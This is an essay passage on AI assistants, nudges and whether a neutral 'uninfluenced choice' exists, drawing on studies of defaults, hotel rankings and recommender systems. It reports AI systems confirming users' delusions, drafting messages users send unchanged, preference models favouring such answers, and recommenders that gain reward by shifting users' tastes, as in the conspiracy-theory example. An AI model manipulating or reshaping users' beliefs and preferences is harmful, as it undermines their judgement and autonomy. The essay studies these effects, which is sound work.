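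Hausman accepts the repair for simple mistakes of fact. Gertrude, in *Hamlet*, drinks poisoned wine because she thinks it is safe, and correcting that belief would show that she doesn't want it. A traveller who books a room "near the beach" without knowing that a motorway lies in between has also made a mistake by their own standards. But Mary had no false beliefs about the mousse. Behavioural economists have also found that people form many preferences while choosing, so an undecided traveller may have no hidden preference between A and B to discover.

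In a 2018 reply, Sunstein returned to an idea from his work with Thaler of looking at what informed people select when they have to choose actively. An operator could show some travellers full details of both hotels, with no default, and then recommend the more popular one to everyone else. This reduces but does not remove the operator's influence over the result. If 55% of the active choosers pick B, that is a poor reason to steer the 45% who would prefer A. The method gives better guidance when most people would choose the same way, such as on whether to accept a hidden cleaning fee.

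Prior approval of the method avoids the circularity more directly. If a traveller chooses "quiet hotels first" before seeing any hotels, tonight's list can't have produced that approval. The approval may still be poorly informed, because the traveller doesn't know which hotels the rule will hide. Over time, the assistant can also influence the approval itself. Koralus warns that widely used decision aids could shape the criteria people use to evaluate choices, including their "further decisions about whether to use such systems". Someone who has followed an assistant's rankings for ten years may approve of its methods largely out of habit. Approval of a specific method, given early and renewed when the user learns its effects, therefore counts for more than a general agreement to be helped.

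To repair the view, Hausman replaces approval with what he calls prudential rules of thumb. A cafeteria manager can justify displaying fruit prominently with three generalisations: fruit is a healthier dessert than mousse, it is good to be healthier, and eating mousse has no other generally important benefit. The manager needn't know what Mary truly wants. Hausman calls these claims uncontroversial, though people who eat mousse for pleasure would dispute the third.

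Such rules justify an assistant in warning a user about bedbugs or a loan at 40% interest. They can't rank a cheap room against a central one, which is the kind of choice that endorsement couldn't settle on its own. Hausman also relies on nudges being weak and easy to ignore, so that a bad generalisation does little damage. An assistant that knows its user well and advises them every day may have a much stronger influence, and would need better evidence that its advice is good for them.

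A stricter test would count approval only when people would give it under either influence. The operator could then cite its guests' approval if both groups preferred A, but not if each preferred its own hotel. Some formal models of changing preferences are meant to make such comparisons precise. In practice, an operator would have to vary the list and question both groups, and guests who have seen only one hotel can't compare the two well. The test is also inconclusive when the groups disagree. But it at least stops an operator from defending a profitable list by citing approval that the opposite list would also have earned.

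More radically, Sugden would stop using preference satisfaction as the measure and ask whether people have the opportunity to get what they might want, even if their wants are unstable. An assistant built on this view would make it easy to see both lists and to change a booking. That protects people who change their minds, though someone who never looks at the second list gains little.

### Good advice that displaces judgement

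Critics think an assistant could weaken its user's judgment even if it knew exactly what the user would endorse. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, describes a hypothetical woman who buys the car her choice engine recommends. The car may be better than the one she would have picked, but she hasn't weighed the trade-offs or questioned her own priorities. If she makes every important decision this way for a decade, she may lose the ability to do either. She would still be free to opt out of the engine's advice, but would no longer be good at judging when to do so.

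The essay relies on a passage in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* that compares judgement to a muscle that strengthens with use. Sunstein reads Mill mainly as arguing that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best, an argument that weakens if AI comes to know those circumstances better. Cosmos Institute answers that Mill also valued choosing for its effect on the chooser. It distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what one wants, from autonomy, the capacity to determine what to want. A choice engine could increase agency while reducing autonomy.

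To correct a user's mistakes, a recommendation engine needs a model of how that person would choose without those mistakes. As Cosmos Institute points out, the engine then sets the standard for what counts as a bias. The user's preferences may also be endogenous, with each accepted recommendation moving them a little closer to the engine's model. Eventually the preferences match the model, and the user's approval is no longer much evidence that the model was right.

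The evidence for a loss of judgement is still indirect. The essay cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it. This shows that help can replace learning, but the experiment tested mathematical skill, which is different from knowing what one wants. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, so the effect depends on how the assistant helps.

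Koralus objects to personalised nudges in particular. Sunstein thinks officials who nudge should be transparent, but Koralus argues that if everyone receives a different nudge, citizens have no shared experience to discuss or protest about. Disclosure would amount to a notice that an assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest", which people would ignore as they ignore cookie banners. Koralus also asks whose agent the assistant is, a question lawyers discuss as a duty of loyalty. A health agency might put a gruesome warning on a soda, but hardly anyone would buy an assistant that showed them one. Koralus concludes that many personalised nudges make sense only under central control. This goes too far, since people do pay for apps that lock them out of social media, though they choose that restriction themselves.

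Koralus is also concerned with what a whole society learns. Employees could sensibly take what they were given under the old final-salary pensions, but that habit became costly when those pensions disappeared. Default enrolment corrects the error, but it may also leave people less practised at financial planning when circumstances change again. Koralus would rather have assistants ask Socratic questions that help users examine their views without steering them to a conclusion. But questions also steer users, as Banchio's restaurant example shows, so a Socratic assistant would have less influence over the user's answer but would still have considerable influence over what the user thinks about.

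Sunstein's *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) suggests how he would reply. He argues there that the best approach depends on the choosers. He sees a strong case for leaving people alone where they differ and are well informed and unbiased. He also thinks nudges are often better than mandates where people differ, though the case for mandates grows where most people make the same mistake. He could therefore say that a choice engine should help people who want help with insurance or fridges and leave alone those who enjoy choosing. He could even count the loss of judgement from delegating too much as an internality, a harm people do to their future selves.

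That answer depends on measuring the harm, which no one can do. The harm the Cosmos Institute describes builds up over hundreds of decisions that each look like an improvement, so an engine that evaluates one purchase at a time won't detect it. The answer is also more convincing for choosing a fridge than for choosing a career, where working out what one wants is a large part of the decision.

### What users endorse in practice

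In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for this kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider someone disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their values. For example, someone who cares about a local forest might ask an assistant to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, then submit a draft that doesn't reflect their position.

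The researchers don't think people lose power over their lives just because they lose a skill. For example, they don't think this happened when satellite navigation replaced steering by the stars. This usefully limits the Cosmos Institute's argument, because it separates the skills people need to judge and act for themselves from those they can safely give up.

Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale, and in a validation test more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was potential distortion of beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle,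 but in under 1% of those about software development. In some of the relationship conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and seemed to send Claude's words unchanged.

The most important results for the endorsement standard come from users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. When conversations contained signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They were well below average if users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, and some of these users wrote things like "it wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted. Ratings stayed above average if users had come to believe something false, and most of these users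 went on believing it.

Approval at the time is therefore a poor guide, and later approval is only somewhat better, because people regret a message that ended a relationship more readily than a false belief they still hold. But the ratings don't show that users preferred the disempowering answers, since they saw no alternative. Only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The researchers also mention that users may have a lasting wish to defer to an AI. If that wish survived reflection, the endorsement standard would permit much of what the study counts as a risk.

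These ratings matter beyond research because developers use similar judgements to train preference models, programs that learn which answers people prefer and then score a new model's answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as the full set.

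*HumanAgencyBench* measures assistants' behaviour rather than users' reactions. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours that they think support human agency. Another model graded the answers, subtracting points for specific faults.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for important missing information | 24.2% |
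| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the request | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as a partner or a financial adviser | 33.0% |

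The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest were already much better at asking questions, scoring 62% to 81%. The differences between developers are more informative. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and were the most likely to leave big decisions to the user, at 59.5%, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But they scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, while Meta's scored 56.2%. In the value manipulation tests, a user might care deeply about something arbitrary, such as palindromes, and have to choose between it and money. A model lost points for steering the user toward the money. By Hausman's rules of thumb, the same advice would probably be justified, since most people are better off with more money.

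The benchmark also departs from the endorsement standard on important decisions. The simulated users ask the model to decide for them and give a reason, often that they are under stress. A model that does as they ask loses points, even though the users approve both in advance and at the time. Sturgeon and colleagues defend this by arguing that people shouldn't rely on current models for major decisions after a single message. That advice is sensible, but it is based on a theory of agency, not on asking users what they would endorse. Ordinary people also disagree about such cases. When 468 of them judged a sample of the answers, individuals agreed only weakly with the average of the others.

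A direct test of the endorsement standard would have to combine these approaches. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of two assistants that steer them in different directions, explain the influence a few months later, and ask whether they approve of it. If both groups approved of their own assistant, the researchers would have found the endogenous preferences that Sugden described. To measure how far either assistant had moved people, they would also need to know what those people would have chosen without it.

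## Whether an uninfluenced choice can be defined

An operator can record what travellers book after using its assistant, but not what they would have booked without any influence. Anyone who wants neutrality of effect therefore has to pick a baseline to stand in for that uninfluenced choice. Any fixed arrangement can serve as a baseline for measuring change, but a baseline for neutrality also requires a reason to regard the choices people make under it as more their own than those they make under another arrangement. Raz thought there were no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another, which is true for some users and some choices but not all.

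### Alphabetical and random order

An alphabetical list of hotels follows a rule that the operator can't bend for a particular user, and it suits people who already know the name they are looking for. But the same hotel always gets the benefit of coming first, and a rival can take that benefit by changing its name. It would be odd to treat what a traveller picks from an alphabetical list as their real choice. Alphabetical order also can't be applied to a news summary.

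A random order spreads the benefit of being listed first across the hotels. To see how it affects travellers, suppose an operator shows hotel A first to 100 randomly chosen travellers and hotel B first to another 100. Hotel A gets 60 bookings from the first group and 40 from the second. The economists Goldin and Reck explain how to interpret such results in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, a 2018 working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020.

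Assume that listing a hotel first never makes anyone less likely to book it. Then the 40 people in every 100 who book A when B comes first would book A under either order, and the 40 who book B when A comes first would book B under either order. The remaining 20 book whichever hotel comes first.

If the operator shuffles the list, each hotel gets about half of those 20 bookings, or about 50 in total. This treats the hotels equally, but position still determines the booking for each of the 20 travellers, because one who booked A would have booked B if the order had been reversed.

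In this example the random order happens to produce the same split as the 80 people with a steady choice, who divide equally between A and B. Goldin and Reck point out that randomising between two frames pulls the result toward 50%, which could change the outcome of a referendum that needs a supermajority. Suppose 56 of 100 voters always support a proposal, 24 always oppose it and 20 follow the wording of the question. Support among voters with a steady view is 70%. If officials print each of two wordings on half the ballots, overall support is 66%, and the proposal fails a two-thirds requirement.

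### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

1. The order doesn't change which hotel a traveller prefers.
2. Chance decides which order each traveller sees.
3. Travellers who would book the same hotel under either order prefer that hotel.
4. Being first on the list never puts anyone off.

An operator can guarantee the second assumption by randomising, but the others can all fail. If travellers read first place as a recommendation, the order gives them a reason to prefer that hotel, and some of the 20 are taking advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that employees read a pension default as a recommendation, because workers who had not been enrolled automatically did not move toward the default contribution rate. That evidence doesn't carry over to people who have asked an assistant for advice.

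The third assumption fails when people make the same mistake under both orders. If A charges a cleaning fee that neither list mentions, some of the 40 who always book A would rather have B.

The fourth assumption matters most with these numbers, because without it they put no limit on how many travellers prefer A. If some travellers distrust whatever comes first, the results would also fit a population in which 60 of every 100 people always book whichever hotel comes first and 40 always book whichever comes second, so that nobody has a steady preference between A and B.

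Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in April 1998. The share of new employees who joined rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. Under the four assumptions, the default did not affect the choices of 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of those employees wanted to be in the plan.

The remaining employees, more than a third of the workforce, followed the default. The share of all employees who want the plan is therefore between 49.1%, if none of this group want to join, and 85.9%, if all of them do. Narrowing that range requires a guess about this group that can't be checked against the enrolment data. If they have the same preferences as colleagues of the same age, sex, race and pay, about 75% of all employees want the plan. If people follow the default when they have little to gain by rejecting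 it, the estimate drops to about 69%.

An operator can learn more about the people who follow the order by making the order matter less, such as by removing a countdown that hurries travellers. Suppose unhurried travellers book A 51 times in 100 when it comes first and 43 times when it comes second. Now 43 always book A, 49 always book B and only 8 follow the order. Of the 12 who have stopped following it, 3 now always book A and 9 always book B, so most of them seem to have preferred B all along.

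This inference also depends on extra time freeing people from the influence of the order without changing what they want. That is plausible for someone who hadn't read to the end of the list, but doubtful for people who form a preference while choosing, as Hausman thinks many do. Their unhurried decision is the result of another influence. Goldin and Reck leave room for the view that people who follow a frame have no preference worth counting. On that view, the calculation covers only the 80, and the other 20 have no baseline.

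### Counting only the choices that do not conflict

Another method is to compare one person's choices under different frames. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a choice situation as a set of options together with an "ancillary condition", a feature such as list order that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone evaluating the choice. Hotel A then counts as better than hotel B for a traveller only if the traveller never books B when A is available.

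The rule identifies the better hotel for each of the 80 travellers who choose the same one under both orders. For the other 20, each hotel is chosen under one order, so neither counts as better and both count as acceptable. Bernheim and Rangel would follow people's choices wherever they give clear guidance and "live with whatever ambiguity remains". They prove that among all rules that never overrule a choice, this one makes the most distinctions. Goldin and Reck object that it gives no guidance about the people whose choices depend on the order. An operator would also have to see the same person choose under both orders, whereas Goldin and Reck's method requires only one choice from each person.

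Someone has to decide which features belong to the options and which are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking which features would stay the same if another person made the decision. A red car is still red if someone else picks it, so colour belongs to the car. The moment when the buyer decides would not carry over to someone else's decision, so it is ancillary. By this test, a hotel's distance from the beach is a feature of the hotel, while its place on the list is ancillary.

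The rule gives fewer clear verdicts as it takes more presentations into account. Some of the 80 travellers who ignore the order might switch if B had a larger photograph, and others if the assistant described A as "basic". Bernheim and Rangel accept that if every conceivable situation is considered, choice might become "essentially useless as a normative guide". They would let an analyst exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. This is sensible, but an analyst who excludes the word "basic" as manipulative has already decided how a fair assistant would describe the hotel. Bernheim later wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer agreed with all the positions he had taken in this earlier work.

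### The status quo

An assistant could instead leave things as they are, by starting from the hotel the traveller booked last year or the one that most visitors book now. Sunstein attacked this idea of neutrality in constitutional law in his 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*, long before he wrote about nudges. The article concerns the period after the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). According to Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein thought the justices' main error was to treat markets under the common law as part of nature and then use them as the baseline for judging what governments did. The justices therefore saw a minimum wage as interference, but did not see the property and contract law behind existing wages as government action.

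Bernstein's article examines the history behind this account, and Sunstein conceded in *Reply* (2003) that his own article "was not a work of legal history". The point about baselines still holds, because it depends on what the law does, not on what the justices had in mind.

In his 1993 book *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein used "status quo neutrality" to name the error of taking what people now have as the baseline, so that "respect for the status quo signals neutrality". He included people's existing preferences as well as their property, and he argued that a government needs a reason even for leaving things alone. An assistant's operator is in a similar position. An assistant that starts from a user's hotel booking last year may preserve the influence of a default on another website, and one that starts from the most popular hotel may preserve the influence of years of paid placement.

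In *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a review of the book, the legal scholar Robert Bennett objected that Sunstein himself relied on the status quo. Sunstein defended existing property rights because they protect people's expectations and let them plan. He also favoured much heavier regulation of broadcasters than of newspapers, which matched American practice. Bennett added that Sunstein never said clearly what counts as a good enough reason to depart from the status quo.

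Sunstein could answer that stable expectations are a reason to keep the status quo, so he was defending it on its merits. That answer gives some support for using the status quo as a baseline, but only where such a reason exists. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, and discusses the view that people may reasonably favour valuable things that already exist. A family that returns to the same guesthouse every summer may value it partly for that history, and an assistant could fairly treat the guesthouse as their starting point. It would make no sense to do the same for a business traveller whose employer's website picked the last hotel.

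### Choosing unaided, and life without the assistant

An assistant could ask for the user's choice before it gives any advice. For example, a nurse deciding between a hospital post and agency work could write down which job she favours, then see later whether the conversation changed her mind. Her note is a real baseline because she knows both jobs and reached her view without the assistant.

The traveller who knows no hotels in the city has nothing to write down. When the assistant lists some, it has to put them in an order. Letting the traveller pick how to sort the list doesn't solve this because, as Bernheim and Rangel observe, allowing someone to choose between choice situations creates another choice situation. Refusing to help sends the traveller to a search engine, which also ranks its results.

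The most natural candidate for an uninfluenced choice is what the user would have done without the assistant. Nobody can observe this for one person, but an operator can estimate an average by giving the assistant to a random half of a group. The other half, however, will be influenced in other ways. Some will use a website that sells its top listings, some will ask a friend, and some will return to last year's hotel. Comparing the two halves shows the effect of replacing those influences with an assistant, which a regulator may well want to know, but it doesn't show how assisted choices differ from uninfluenced ones. The comparison also becomes harder to make as assistants spread, because people who don't use one still face prices and reviews that other people's assistants have affected.

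Matching this baseline would often be a bad goal. An assistant that matched it exactly would leave the traveller in the room beside the motorway. A good estimate of what users would choose without the assistant shows only how much it influenced them, and the operator still has to judge whether that influence was welcome.

### Measuring a "natural" change in preferences

The problem is harder over months or years, because people's tastes change with or without an assistant. Machine-learning researchers have tried to define a baseline that allows for this. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies programs that choose what to show in a feed. If developers train such a program to maximise users' long-term engagement, it can score higher by shifting users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, for instance because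 the site has more material for them.

Carroll and colleagues wanted developers to estimate such shifts before releasing a recommender. Their method trains a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model learns to infer users' changing preferences, then simulates how preferences would develop under a new recommender. The developer compares the result with a "safe" course of change.

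One safe baseline is for users' preferences to stay as they began, but this would penalise every change of taste, including changes that users would have welcomed. The researchers prefer to compare against how preferences would change "naturally". Ideally, that would mean how someone's tastes would develop if they could see everything available and had full control over the process. Nobody has data on such a person, so the researchers instead used a recommender that picks items at random.

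They then compared how much users value the items they choose with how much the same users would have valued those items if their tastes had developed naturally. A large gap suggests the recommender has created the tastes it satisfies. In training, they rewarded a recommender for choosing items that would also suit users' initial and natural tastes.

In simulations, this made a large difference. A recommender that pursued only long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, but −0.08 when the researchers judged its items by users' initial tastes and −1.09 when they judged them by users' natural tastes. With the added rewards, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but which would matter to a company that depends on advertising.

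All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the environment so that a long-term recommender would perform better by changing users' tastes. The results show that the method can detect and reduce a shift when developers know what a natural course looks like, but not that a random feed is natural. Users' tastes drifted under the random recommender too, in the opposite direction from their drift under the other recommenders. A random feed also reflects what the site holds. If most of its videos are about football, most of the feed will be too, and some viewers will come to like football.

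### When an assistant can change what the user wants

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should aim at if it can change its user's preferences. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a task for a learning program. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The program looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, that earns the highest total score.

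Carroll and colleagues add the user's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how the user judges what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*θ. An action can now change the user as well as the world, so *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) gives the probability of each new state *s*′ and cognitive state θ′, given the current state *s*, cognitive state θ and action *a*. The same action can score well under the user's current reward function and badly under the one they have later. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under the reward function of every θ the user could reach.

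Their main example is a system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further exposure at 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is positive after three exposures, and the policy with the highest total is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Bob ends up approving of an influence he would have rejected at the start, like the hotel guests whose approval came from the list that steered them.

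The researchers compare eight objectives a developer could give the system. They differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step | The system gains by creating a user who is easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | The user can't outgrow their first preferences |
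| Natural shifts reward | That of the user as they would have become without the system | The system can't help users improve on that course, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, provided preferences develop as they would without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
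| Privileged reward | That of one version of the user, picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues show that a system using initial reward can still have an incentive to influence people, even though it gains nothing from a later change of mind. Their example is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life. He then hates it, but the assistant keeps pushing because only his original judgement counts.

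Shortening the period over which the system plans doesn't reliably help either. A system that plans only one or two steps ahead gains nothing from converting Bob. But a clickbait headline brings an immediate reward, and only a system that plans further ahead will account for the user's later loss of trust.

The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the user would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among the allowed policies, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, since both allow action only where different points of view agree. A warning about bedbugs would probably pass, because every version of the traveller would want to avoid them. Recommending a central hotel would fail if the traveller could come to prefer a quiet suburb and regret the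 extra cost. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is leaving him alone.

The formal model can't separate bad influence from good. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Bob's numbers could also describe a pupil who dreads a first piano lesson and later loves the instrument. A developer has to judge whether Bob's case is more like corruption or education before choosing an objective.

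The model also assumes a baseline. It defines influence as any difference between how the user's preferences develop with the system and how they would develop if the system did nothing. Three of the eight objectives rely on the same comparison. It isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for an assistant, since refusing to answer or giving a random answer can also influence people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and advise developers to be more cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define. Their advice implies that developers of general-purpose assistants should be very cautious.

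### Where a baseline exists

A baseline exists for users who already knew the options and had a settled preference between them before the conversation began. The nurse with a written note has one, and so does the traveller with €90 to spend, as long as the prices are correct. For these users, neutrality of effect is a coherent goal, and departures from it are fairly easy to detect.

When many people choose between the same few options, an operator can estimate how many choose differently when the order of the options changes, though not what they would have chosen uninfluenced. The operator can try to reduce that number, as in the example where unhurried travellers followed the order less often. This goal needs no baseline, because the operator is comparing one order with another. But it isn't enough by itself, because an assistant that disparaged hotel B under both orders might lead everyone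 to book A both times, and the operator would then find that order had no effect.

There is no uninfluenced choice to use as a baseline for a traveller with no preference between price and location, for most readers of a news summary, or for someone whose tastes an assistant has shaped for ten years. A developer can still compare their choices with those of people who use a search engine or an earlier version of the assistant. But this measures the difference between two influences, and anyone who calls one of them neutral should give users a reason for using it as the baseline.

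## How strongly defaults and order move people and AI agents

How much the lack of a neutral baseline matters depends on how often presentation changes what people choose. Critics of neutrality usually cite two famous studies, on pensions and organ donation, in which defaults had very large effects. Both effects look much smaller when researchers measure money saved and organs donated rather than the number of people enrolled.

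### Pension savers and organ donors

In Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's 2001 pension study, automatic enrolment raised participation among a firm's new employees from 49% to 86%, a change in behaviour that few policies of any kind match. Goldin and Reck later reanalysed the same firm's records.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought*, examined what happened to savings after nine American firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. If one extrapolates from an employee's first year and assumes that 85% of people accept the yearly increases, as the early research suggested, the policies seem to raise saving by 2.6% of income. When Choi and colleagues counted everything they could, the increase was 0.6% of income.

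The effect shrank for several reasons. Employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually did so, or raised their contributions faster than the others. Many people opted out of the yearly increases. Across 21 firms, 43% accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third. Employees also changed jobs often, sometimes before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and when they left, they cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Nine firms is a small sample, but Choi and colleagues cite larger datasets with similar losses.

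The default can still be strong at the moment of choice, even if later choices undo its effect. Pension savers have decades to make such choices, but a traveller has almost no chance to after a hotel is booked. The enrolment figure is therefore the better comparison for an assistant that books hotel A unless the user objects, and the savings figure is better for a subscription that the user can review every month.

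In their 2003 organ donation study, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and say whether they would be donors there. Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us* reports that 42% agreed when the default was not to donate and 82% when the default was to donate. Some people chose with no default, and 79% of them agreed. So the non-donor default seems to have lowered agreement more than the donor default raised it, at least in an imaginary decision.

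Johnson and Goldstein compared organ donation across European countries. Fewer than 30% of people counted as donors where they had to sign up, and more than 85% did where they had to object. But the higher figure includes everyone who never thought about the matter. A transplant also requires a death that leaves usable organs, a hospital that identifies the donor and, in many countries, relatives who agree. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that countries with a donor default had about 16% more actual donors, and other differences between the countries' health systems may explain part of that.

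### The quarrel over the averages

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. On average, a default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68). Columbia Business School translates this as people choosing the preselected one of two options 27 percent more often. Results varied widely, with several studies finding no significant effect and two finding that the default made people less likely to choose the preselected option.

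In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds and reported an average effect size of 0.43. Critics replied in the same journal that the published studies were a biased sample, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish trials that found no effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data by averaging over several statistical models of this bias, weighting the better-fitting models more heavily. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections.

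| Analysis | What it averages | *d* before correction | *d* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults only | 0.68 | – |
| Mertens and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
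| Maier and colleagues | Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The average effect of 0.04 combines nudges as different as calorie labels and pension enrolment. Maier and colleagues found that the effects of most kinds of nudge still varied a good deal after the correction, so some may work well while many do nothing.

For defaults, the correction is inconclusive. Maier and colleagues' estimate of 0.12 has an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and the data are about equally consistent with no effect and some effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the odds shifted to about three to one in favour of an effect. But these estimates are for a group of interventions that includes more than defaults, and neither set of critics analysed defaults separately. Szaszi and colleagues did name defaults as an exception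 to their warning against expecting large and consistent effects. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, a 2023 analysis of a different collection of studies, estimated an effect of 0.58 for defaults, based on 14 results, and 0.28 for all interventions together.

Defaults probably do have a real effect, though one smaller than 0.68. Selective publication can inflate the average of many small, noisy experiments, but it can't easily produce a 37-point jump among the new employees of a large company.

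In a 2022 paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every trial, published or not, from two large American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, a nudge raised the share who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by the small size of academic trials. Because the government trials mostly tested letters, emails and reminders, the 1.4-point figure is a fair guide to the effect an assistant might have by adding an encouraging sentence, but a poor one for preselecting a hotel.

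### Expedia's shuffled hotels

The travel site Expedia ran an experiment similar to the hotel request. In about a third of 166,036 hotel searches made over eight months in 2012 and 2013, the site listed the hotels in random order instead of by predicted relevance. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, used these random lists to separate the effect of a hotel's position in the list from the effect of its quality.

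Travellers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to click on a hotel in the first five places in the list than on a similar one below the twentieth. The advantage was 2.7 points for the sixth to tenth places and 0.8 for the sixteenth to twentieth. But once travellers had clicked on a hotel, its place made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. Hotels near the top still got more bookings because more people had clicked on them.

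People might click on the hotels at the top of a list because they assume those are better, or because looking further takes effort. To test this, Ursu used the fact that Expedia sometimes inserted an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount, which pushed the hotels under it down a place. Travellers then clicked on those hotels less. Ursu concluded that this was because of the effort of looking, since the advertisement gave them no information about the hotels it displaced.

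The published version of *The Power of Rankings* values moving up one place on a list of hotels at $1.92 on average, in data where a typical room cost $160 a night. Earlier estimates ran as high as $35, but they came from ordinary lists, where the site had already put the most suitable hotels first. That makes it hard to tell whether people chose a hotel because it was at the top or because it suited them. Ursu's estimate uses shuffled lists, but Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data leave out travellers who looked at a list and gave up.

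When an assistant names two hotels in a short paragraph, the user will probably read about both, so if the Expedia result holds, putting A before B may change little. Choosing which two of the city's hotels to name matters more, because the ones left out are even less visible than those in thirtieth place on Expedia. The assistant can also add a recommendation, such as "I'd go for B", which the shuffled lists didn't include.

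Few experiments have varied the order or number of options in a chatbot's own answer. *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) describes a related experiment, which gave people a fixed menu of magazine subscriptions that the chatbot had not written. Some menus included a decoy, an inferior option that makes an expensive one look better, to test whether a chatbot's help would weaken the decoy's influence. For lists that an assistant writes itself, experiments that shuffle search results are still the best guide.

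### Google users who tried Bing

A default can also influence choices by keeping people from learning about the alternatives. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users through an online survey panel and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final analysis included 1,461 people.

When the researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it, only 1.2% chose Bing. On this evidence, Google's default position looks harmless, because nearly everyone who has Google as their default wants it.

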